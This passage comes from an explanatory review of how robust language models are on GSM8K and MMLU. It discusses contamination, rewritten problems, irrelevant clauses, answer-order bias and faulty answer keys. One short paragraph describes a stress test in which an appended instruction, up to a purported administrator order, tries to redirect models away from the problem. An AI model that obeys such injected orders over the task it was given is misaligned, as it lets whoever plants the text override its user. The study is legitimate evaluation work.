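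McCoy and colleagues expect weaker effects in people because people can hold a procedure in mind and apply it to any shift. This is plausible, since someone with the alphabet written on two strips of paper can decode a shift of 12 as easily as one of 13. But GPT-4 had to answer at once, without any such aid, while o1, which could work through the problem before answering, nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks on ordinary material. Some of the apparent difference between models and people may therefore have come from making models answer without working. The effect of improbable answers is more likely to be a real difference, because it remained large in o1, but McCoy and colleagues did not test people on the same sentences.

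## GSM8K problems rewritten: fresh problems, new numbers and irrelevant sentences

Nearly all school mathematics exams contain word problems. Researchers can test what a high score on those problems means by changing them and giving models the new versions. GSM8K suits this well because its problems are short and easy to score.

A model with a high GSM8K score might do worse on changed problems for two reasons. One is contamination, a real risk because GSM8K has been public since 2021. The other is that the model has learned patterns common to ordinary word problems and applies them whether or not they fit. These explanations need different tests, because memorized answers should not help on any new problem, while learned patterns should still work on new problems of the ordinary kind and fail on problems that break them.

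### Fresh problems of the same kind

To test for contamination, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a substitute for GSM8K that no model could have seen. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and called the new set GSM1k. Paid annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps, without help from any language model. One of the results asks how many weeks Marge must work, at $15 an hour for 30 hours a week, to buy a $3,600 car. (The answer is 8.)

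Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. The answers to the remaining problems still tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K. Models do worse with larger numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the answers in the two sets similar in size, which left 1,205.

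The comparison depends on this matching, which Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them to find the odd one out. The participants picked correctly 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two older models that were unlikely to have seen GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets. This last check is the weakest, since one of them, GPT-2, solved less than 1% of either set. But the results with people suggest that the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier, so their difficulty would not explain a model's lower score on them.

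| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
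| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The drops were concentrated in certain model families. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K in almost every size and version, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families did so to a lesser extent. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. GPT-4 did slightly better on the new problems, even though its pretraining data included problems from the GSM8K training set.

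The results for individual models are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Zhang and colleagues used a different set of solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's grew from 0.5 to 3.5. Broadly the same model families stood out under both prompts.

The largest drop was 8 points, so memory of the test cannot explain most of any model's score. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for why the leading models showed little or no drop. Either these models had learned to solve such problems well enough that having seen some of them made no difference, or their developers had been more careful to keep test problems out of the training data. The researchers lean towards the first, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without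 a drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

### Do the models remember GSM8K?

Since training on a text makes it more probable to a model, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems, using the average

(1/c) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

where c is the number of characters in the text. Dividing by characters rather than tokens makes the figure comparable between models that cut text up differently.

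Models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The abstract labels this figure r², but the analysis reports it as the plain correlation. Its square is about 0.13, so most of the difference between models must come from other factors or from noise.

Math-Shepherd was an exception, with one of the largest drops even though it gave GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to reward good solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K solutions leaked that way. The Llemma models were also exceptions, because they gave the text high probabilities but had hardly any drop. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, which evidently did little to inflate the models' scores.

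Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on the test problems, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by building several versions of the model and releasing the one with the best score. These choices, rather than next-token prediction, make the score misleading. Drilling pupils on past papers can make school exam scores misleading in the same way.

### One problem in many versions

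GSM1k deliberately used ordinary problems, so a model that relied on the patterns of such problems could do well on it too. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this second explanation in *GSM-Symbolic*. The team, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models: 21 open models with at most 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI.

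One template is about a collection of toys. The first two steps below come from the published template, and the last two illustrate how it works.

1. **The original problem.** There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. The number of bouncy balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.
2. **The template.** There are x blocks, y stuffed animals and z rings, and the answer is total − (x + y + z). Each of x, y and z lies between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200.
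3. **A new version.** With 60 blocks, 45 stuffed animals, 70 rings and 300 toys in all, the answer is 300 − 175 = 125.
4. **The same version with an irrelevant clause.** Six of the stuffed animals are a bit smaller than the others. The answer is still 125, but a model that takes away the six small animals gets 300 − 169 = 131.

In other sets, the researchers made the problems longer by adding clauses. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. An added clause lowers the rate again after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces it to $18.

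The table gives the percentage that six of the models solved.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
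| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more. They took their overall results as a sign that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

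The effect of changing names and numbers fits that reading, but it fits contamination just as well. A memorized answer is still right when only the names change, but wrong when the numbers change.

The longer problems are also weak evidence, because every extra step gives people as well as models another chance to slip. Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 82% to 45% does seem too steep for the number of steps alone to explain. A model that gets each of four steps right 95% of the time solves about 81% of the problems, and two more steps of the same difficulty would lower that only to about 74%. But a discount that applies only above a certain amount is a harder step than an addition, and nobody measured how much the same clauses would lower a pupil's score.

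### How much of the drop is chance?

The new versions of a problem differ only in names and numbers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it striking that accuracy varied between the 50 sets at all. For Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy on the best and worst sets differed by about 15 percentage points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a reply by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov on the site ICLR Blogposts, calculates how much variation to expect from chance.

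If a model has the same probability p of solving any problem, the number it solves in a set of 100 follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)). For p = 0.82, that is about 3.8 problems. The observed figure for Phi-3.5-mini was 3.4. With 50 sets and a standard deviation of 3.8, the best and worst scores would typically be about 17 points apart, so a gap of 15 is not unusual. Ivanova and colleagues think the real variation is smaller than the formula predicts because some templates are easy and others hard, while the formula uses the same p for all of them.

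The formula also predicts more variation as accuracy falls towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the growing variation on longer problems as a sign that pattern matching was getting harder for the models. Lower accuracy explains most of this growth, though perhaps not all. On problems with two extra clauses, Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation was 6.3, while the formula predicts 5.0.

The same reasoning applies to the drop itself. A score of 88 out of 100 on the original problems is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 80% and 93%, and 82.1% lies within that range. Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the rewritten problems and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. Two of those four results look doubtful because the published table gives Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version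 the same score and standard deviation on the rewritten problems, and does the same for Gemma 7B. Someone may have copied one score into both rows.

A non-significant result does not rule out a drop, however, because with only 100 original problems, a real loss of 5 or 6 points would often go undetected. Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline when they looked at seven unrelated models together.

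In a revised version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a pupil who can do the easy half of a test and none of the hard half will score 50% every time. Someone who has understood a problem should solve it again when only the names change, and Gemma 2 9B did not always do so. This holds for a perfect reasoner, but people also miscopy numbers and lose track. The researchers assumed that people very rarely make such mistakes on these problems, but did not test this.

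### Did the new numbers make the arithmetic harder?

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the toy template cannot produce the original problem. The original total was 62 and the answer 14, but the template allows only totals of at least 100 and answers of at least 85. The new numbers are larger, and small models make more mistakes when they add larger numbers.

To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models correctly added numbers of different lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, they calculated an 82.1% chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right with the template's numbers, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's actual loss of 5.9 points over all 100 templates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because the calculation covers one template, it shows only that arithmetic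 could explain much of the drop for some models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic differently, by going through the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four calculations per problem, the extra errors would lower its score by about 2 points. Its score fell by 8, so arithmetic errors seem to explain only a small part of this model's drop.

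Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. This gave them results for each problem and let them account for the difficulty of each template. Eight models showed a significant difference between the original problems and the new versions. The new versions had larger numbers overall, and when they accounted for this, four of the eight differences were no longer significant.

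They also changed the prompts for these eight models and found different weaknesses. Phi-2's difference disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma 2B improved when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they could find was that the models were repeating learned patterns. So the original reading looks right for only two of the 20 models, all of which are small and by now old. GPT-4o had lost only 0.1 points on the new versions.

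### Irrelevant sentences

The drops from irrelevant clauses are much too large to be due to chance. Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 percentage points, the source of the often-quoted "up to 65%". The most robust of the 25 models, o1-preview, lost nearly 19. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was significant for every model.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem gives the current prices of some school supplies, which add up to $291, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what the buyer should pay now, o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

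Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by first showing them eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. This made little difference to some models, but a few otherwise weaker ones improved a great deal. The researchers suggest that the problems in the training data contained only the information needed to solve them, so models learned to turn every statement into an operation.

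People might learn the same habit. School problems seldom contain unnecessary numbers, so a pupil may reasonably assume that every number matters. Some of the irrelevant clauses are more misleading than others. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation does not change the prices, but the word "if" makes it look like a condition. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor the later studies below gave the altered problems to people, so it is unknown whether pupils would lose 2 points or 30.

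*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tries to separate irrelevant clauses from ambiguous ones. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the study. On the whole set, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On the problems with those clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

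The effect vanished because of the choice of clauses, not because models had improved, since this GPT-4o was the version from August 2024. Some of the rejected clauses do change the answer, such as one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three. But GPT-5.5 also rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader of a question about today's price should ignore. Using the old price would be close to the mistake o1-preview made with last year's prices. The sorting therefore probably removed some fair but tempting clauses along with the unfair ones, and the true effect on these models may lie between the two results. The sorting was also unreliable, since Claude Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 kept 12%.

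### Stronger and weaker changes to the same 100 problems

Most of these tests change a problem in one way and by one amount. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid altered the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at up to five levels. Language models wrote the changes and helped check them, and 4,473 altered problems passed. The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open model Phi-4-mini. Golsefid counted a model as having collapsed at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged problems.

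No model collapsed when the problems were paraphrased or laid out differently, and only Phi-4-mini collapsed on spelling mistakes. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed when irrelevant sentences were added, and it did so at the mildest level. By a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, o4-mini solved 97% of the problems with irrelevant sentences, compared with 98% of the originals. Phi-4-mini was hardly affected either, although it was the weakest model on the unchanged problems, so a model that is better at mathematics is not necessarily harder to distract.

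All four models had two weaknesses. One was to conflicting instructions, where a sentence after the problem tells the model to do something else. This sentence ranges from a mild suggestion at the lowest level to a purported order from an administrator at the highest. The two stronger models' performance collapsed only at the highest level. Whether this is a failure of reasoning is debatable, because a model may have solved the problem before obeying the order.

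The other weakness was problems that have no answer because they assume something impossible. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini pointed out the impossibility only 7–8% of the time, while Phi-4-mini did so 47% of the time. GSM8K can't test for this, since all its problems are supposed to have answers. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have pushed the models towards giving one. Still, under the same prompt they recognised at least 92% of the problems that lacked essential information, so they could decline when a gap was obvious. GPT-4o mini graded these responses, including its own, which is another reason for caution.

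These four models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The results show that some models from 2025 could already ignore irrelevant sentences almost completely, but a failure remained that GSM8K does not test for.

### Where the mistake arises inside a model

A wrong answer to the kiwi problem could come from misreading the story, choosing the wrong operations or bad arithmetic. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026), Qu and Gomes looked for the mistake in the model's internal activity. They mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that processes text through 80 layers, each working on the output of the one before. They repeated the work on two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B.

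They first studied how the model solves problems without a distraction. In a well-known GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. Qu and Gomes identified four stages:

1. By about layer 22, the model has dropped the story. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity can no longer tell whether the problem was about Janet or ducks.
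2. By layer 36, the model has settled which operations the problem needs, here two subtractions and a multiplication.
3. At layer 40, the actual numbers appear at the point where the model is about to answer.
4. By layer 80, the classifier can read off the final answer with 93% accuracy.

The second stage was the hardest to establish because the same plan can take many equivalent forms, so there is no single pattern for a classifier to detect. Qu and Gomes therefore copied internal activity from one problem into another that needed one more operation, and checked at which layer this changed what the model did. The result suggested that the second stage takes place between layers 22 and 36.

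Irrelevant clauses caused errors in this planning stage. A small group of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, passed on the irrelevant clause. Some pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the heads that pushed against the wrong plan, the model solved 51% of the problems it had failed because of the clause. When they switched off either kind on problems the model normally solved, accuracy collapsed, so the model also needs these heads for ordinary problems.

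This makes the choice between reasoning and pattern matching look too simple. The model forms a plan and carries it out, but the plan can include an irrelevant number. o1-mini's answer to the kiwi problem fits this explanation, since every calculation was correct and only the decision to subtract was wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models learned from problems in which every number was needed. That would also fit, but none of these studies varied the training, so it is untested. If they are right, the fault comes from the nature of school problems at least as much as from next-token prediction, and training on problems with irrelevant details might remove it.

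## MMLU: answer order, wrong answer keys and what the total score tracks

Each MMLU question lists the right answer with three wrong ones, and the model only has to pick a letter, whereas on GSM8K it has to produce a number. A model can therefore get an MMLU question right without knowing the subject. For some questions, the answer key is wrong. The total score is an average over 57 subjects, so it can hide what a model is good at.

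### Changing the order and the labels

The position of the correct answer should not matter to someone who knows it. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. Llama 30B, an early open model, scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with the correct answers all at A and 41.2% with them all at D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 60.9% (at D) to 74.2% (at C).

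Ordinary MMLU scores hide this bias. Llama 30B's four scores average 53.4%, almost the same as its original score, because MMLU spreads its correct answers over all four letters. The model's gains on questions with the answer at A offset its losses on those with the answer at D.

The models' bias might be toward certain letters or certain places in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first option or the last, and GPT-3.5's bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters and had it write out the option it chose, its bias fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on their measure, which is zero when a model finds the correct answer equally often at every letter. GPT-3.5's bias was therefore mostly toward letters, though some other models remained clearly biased without them.

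Zheng and colleagues describe the effect with a product much like the one for ciphers:

P(letter) ∝ P(letter, whatever it stands for) × P(option is right, whatever its letter)

Here too, the preference matters most when the model is unsure of the content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small model, is asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. Phi-3-mini chose A in all four orders, so it was right only when heat was at A. When heat was at B, the model gave it a probability of 44% and gave 56% to electrical, which was now at A, so it had narrowed the choice to heat and whichever option was at A.

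Next-token prediction may partly explain why models choose some answer letters more often than others, since the original MMLU scoring compares the probabilities of four letters as the next token. But the frequency of letters in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because models of different sizes in the same family had the same training data and still differed in which letters they chose most often.

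*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 open models and found that small changes of format moved some of them by up to eight places in the ranking. Yi-6B fell from third place to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the answer letters, or when it was given one option at a time. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B never moved more than two places.

Some of the reported drops overstate the effect of answer order. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found drops of 6.2% to 27.2% in ten open models. They compared the ordinary score with the share of questions that a model got right in both the original order and a shuffled one. This removes many lucky guesses, as they intended, but it also lowers the score of a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on order.

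A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would get k + (1 − k)/4 of the questions right in any one order, and k + (1 − k)/16 right in both orders. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 80.3%, which makes k about 0.74 and gives a predicted score of 75.4% for both orders. The actual score was 75.3%, so guessing can explain the whole drop. Falcon 40B Instruct had the largest drop, from 54.7% to 39.8%. Guessing alone would have lowered its score to 43.4%, which leaves less than 4 points for the change of order to explain.

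Reasoning models' scores change much less when the answer options are reordered. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% and 98.0%. Two small reasoning models switched between right and wrong on 25–30% of the questions, about equally in each direction. One went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 158, which looks more like unstable guessing than a preference for a particular answer letter.

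Answer order still affects some models' scores. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical benchmarks. On one small set, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs when the options were shuffled and by 2 points when their order was fixed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffling and by 2 or 3 without.

### Answering by elimination or from the options alone

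In the MMLU question about the list from 25 to 100, anyone who sees that the list is long can rule out 22 and 23 without counting, and then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Pupils learn to do this, which takes some knowledge, but less than working out the answer.

A model can also eliminate a wrong option for a wrong reason and still choose the right answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined the explanations that open models gave on Spain's exam for specialist medical training. The share of correct answers with such an error ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 27B to 38% for Qwen3 8B. These figures are approximate because a language model judged the reasons and made some mistakes.

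Models can sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave models only the answer options, and in 11 of 12 cases they scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Larger models tended to do best.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied how answer options can reveal the right answer in 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". The first phrase is in the Civil Code and the second isn't legal language, so someone who knows the code can rule out the wrong option without reading the question. Simple cues helped much less. Always picking the option with the most words would score only 30%.

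Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly when shown only the answer options. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku could regularly answer this way, which left 8,128. On those, again with only the options, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Filtering a test with one model may therefore leave questions that a better model can still answer from the options alone.

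A model that favors one answer letter can seem able to answer from the options alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but it chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other letter. After Ovcharov corrected for such preferences, GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, models shown only the options scored at chance. Its options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question, so they contain no clues to the answer on their own.

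*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes dropping the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. The tested model can then no longer eliminate options, use clues in them or favour certain letters. This method changed the ranking of several models, but its scores depend on the second model's judgement.

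### When "none of the others" is the right answer

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 MMLU questions and in a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exam.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, answer replaced | Unpublished exam, original | Unpublished exam, answer replaced |
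|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on memory, since the new correct answer, "none of the others", has no connection in words or ideas with the question. But random guessing would score about 25%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, so it must have chosen the new option less often than chance. They suggest this is because exams often include that option but it is seldom right, which might also lead a pupil who has done many past papers to avoid it.

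The changed question is also harder because a model has to reject each of three options written to be tempting, rather than just find one option better than the rest. If it correctly rejects each one 90% of the time, independently, it rejects all three only 73% of the time.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran the same test on questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and had the models reason step by step. Of the 100 questions they changed, a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now right in only 68. Medical questions often ask for the best of several reasonable actions, so when the best is removed, the second best may be defensible. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used about 95% of MMLU's test questions, so some of the drop they measured may come from questions where another option was still acceptable.

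On the 68 checked questions, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini's from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the study's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. The two reasoning models lost the least, but the set is small, and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 9 points is only six questions.

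A more recent test suggests that the weakness persists in some current models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gave models 70 cases and added "None of the above" to the options. The correct diagnosis was missing from the options in 18 cases. GPT-6 Luna chose "None of the above" in 4 of those 18 and in none of the other 52. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of the 18 but also in 32 of the 52, so it was no better at recognising that a diagnosis was missing.

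### Faulty questions and scores above 90%

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They called this set of 5,700 questions MMLU-Redux. After weighting the subjects by size, they estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. These errors include wrong answer keys, unclear questions, unclear options, and questions with no right answer or more than one.

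Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked and a wrong key in about a third. Logical fallacies followed with errors in 26%, and college chemistry had more than 20%. Many of the errors seem to come from copying the questions. In some chemistry questions that ran over several lines, part of the question became option A and option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which it doesn't include.

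Faulty questions limit what a high score can show. A model that answered every sound question correctly but never matched the key on a faulty one would score 93.5%. If it matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones, as it would by guessing at random, it would score about 95%. A model that scores 90% could have answered anywhere from 89% to 96% of the sound questions correctly, depending on how often it matched the key on the faulty ones. A 2-point gap between two models that score above 90% amounts to about 280 questions. MMLU has roughly 900 faulty ones, so the gap may not show which model knows more.

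Errors in the test can also inflate a model's score. A model that has memorised the test will match a wrong answer key, while one that can solve the question should not. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. They see this as possible evidence of memorisation, though the keyed answer to an unclear question can also be easy to guess.

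"Are We Done with MMLU?" also reports large changes in ranking. Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th in virology to first when only sound questions counted. However, the first ranking comes from a leaderboard of more than 50 models, and the second compares only ten. The second also uses just 43 questions, so the top score of 93% and the bottom score of 86% are only three questions apart. The rise in Llama 3.1 405B's score, from 57% to 93%, is more convincing.

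Strong models can help find faulty questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. In three that it prints, the models give the same answer, which differs from the key. One of these refers to a missing figure, and another has a garbled correct option. No clinician had reviewed the 107 questions, and models can share a mistake, so their agreement is a reason to check the key rather than proof that it's wrong.

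### What the total score follows

Even with perfect questions, a total has to combine many subjects. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, argue that MMLU's total mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts and gives too little weight to reasoning. They use item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In their two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

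P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a question has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance of answering it correctly, a model of ability 1 has 50%, and a model of ability 2 has 73%. If the discrimination is 2, the chances become 12%, 50% and 88%, so the answer is better evidence of which model is stronger.

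Paquin and Jain fitted this formula to about 14 million answers from 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU's 14,042 test questions. The models come from an older public ranking, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. The newer families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, date from 2024. Many of the models are near copies of one another, and there are only 50 distinct combinations of family and size. The results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

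The total MMLU score tracks accuracy on non-STEM subjects more closely than accuracy on STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). On a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical, the total's agreement was 0.989 with non-STEM accuracy and 0.963 with STEM accuracy. Much of this difference arises because 78% of the questions are non-STEM. When Paquin and Jain used equal numbers of questions from both groups, the non-STEM figure fell to 0.976, which halved the gap.

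They also warn that someone who picks the top 50 models by total score would miss 22% of the top 50 in STEM. In their own checks, however, random groups of whole subjects also changed 22% of the top 50, and random sets of questions of the same size as the STEM set changed 14%. Any group of 19 subjects would probably give a somewhat different top 50.

MMLU's total score combines STEM and non-STEM ability, which are distinct but closely correlated. Paquin and Jain estimate the correlation at 0.965, or 0.977 by a second method. Both estimates are reliably below 1, and a statistical model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ability. But a correlation of 0.965 means that the two abilities share 93% of their variance, and one number describes both quite well for most of the language models tested. Exceptions include Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability was 0.88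 standard deviations above its non-STEM ability.

The high correlation doesn't prove that facts and reasoning are one ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. These 1,000 models differ in size by a factor of more than 50,000, which could have the same effect. The correlation might be lower among models of similar strength. STEM and non-STEM are also poor stand-ins for reasoning and facts. College biology counts as STEM but needs a lot of recall, while formal logic mostly tests reasoning but counts as non-STEM.

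Paquin and Jain tried to measure the demands of each question more directly, using nine features of its wording. Together these explained less than 4% of the differences in difficulty. Only one feature, the density of names of people, places and the like, had a clearly different relationship with difficulty in STEM and non-STEM questions under their strictest test. The study gives a good reason to report STEM and non-STEM scores separately, but only weak evidence that MMLU's total score measures retrieval at the expense of reasoning.

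### Which problems are peculiar to language models

Ruling out options and spotting telltale ones would help any test-taker who knows something about the subject. Ovcharov didn't test people, so it is unclear whether a lawyer could match GPT-5.6 without seeing the questions. An average dominated by the larger group of subjects would also be misleading in a school report. Whoever compiled the test is responsible for wrong answer keys, and if an error arose in copying, it didn't affect the people who sat the original exam.

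Of these problems, the preference for particular answer letters is the strongest candidate for a weakness of language models. Reordering options affects people too, but Alzahrani and colleagues note that the effect is usually small, far smaller than Llama 30B's 27-point swing. The preference doesn't show up in ordinary exam scores, as McCoy and colleagues would expect, and it arises when the model assigns a probability to the next token. It has also shrunk the most, since GPT-5's LSAT score hardly changed.

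The losses from "none of the others" are still hard to explain. Bedi and colleagues did not test people, and medical students might also lose many points when the answer they expect is missing from the list.

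## Spain's 2026 health specialty exams: do models find the same questions hard as people do?

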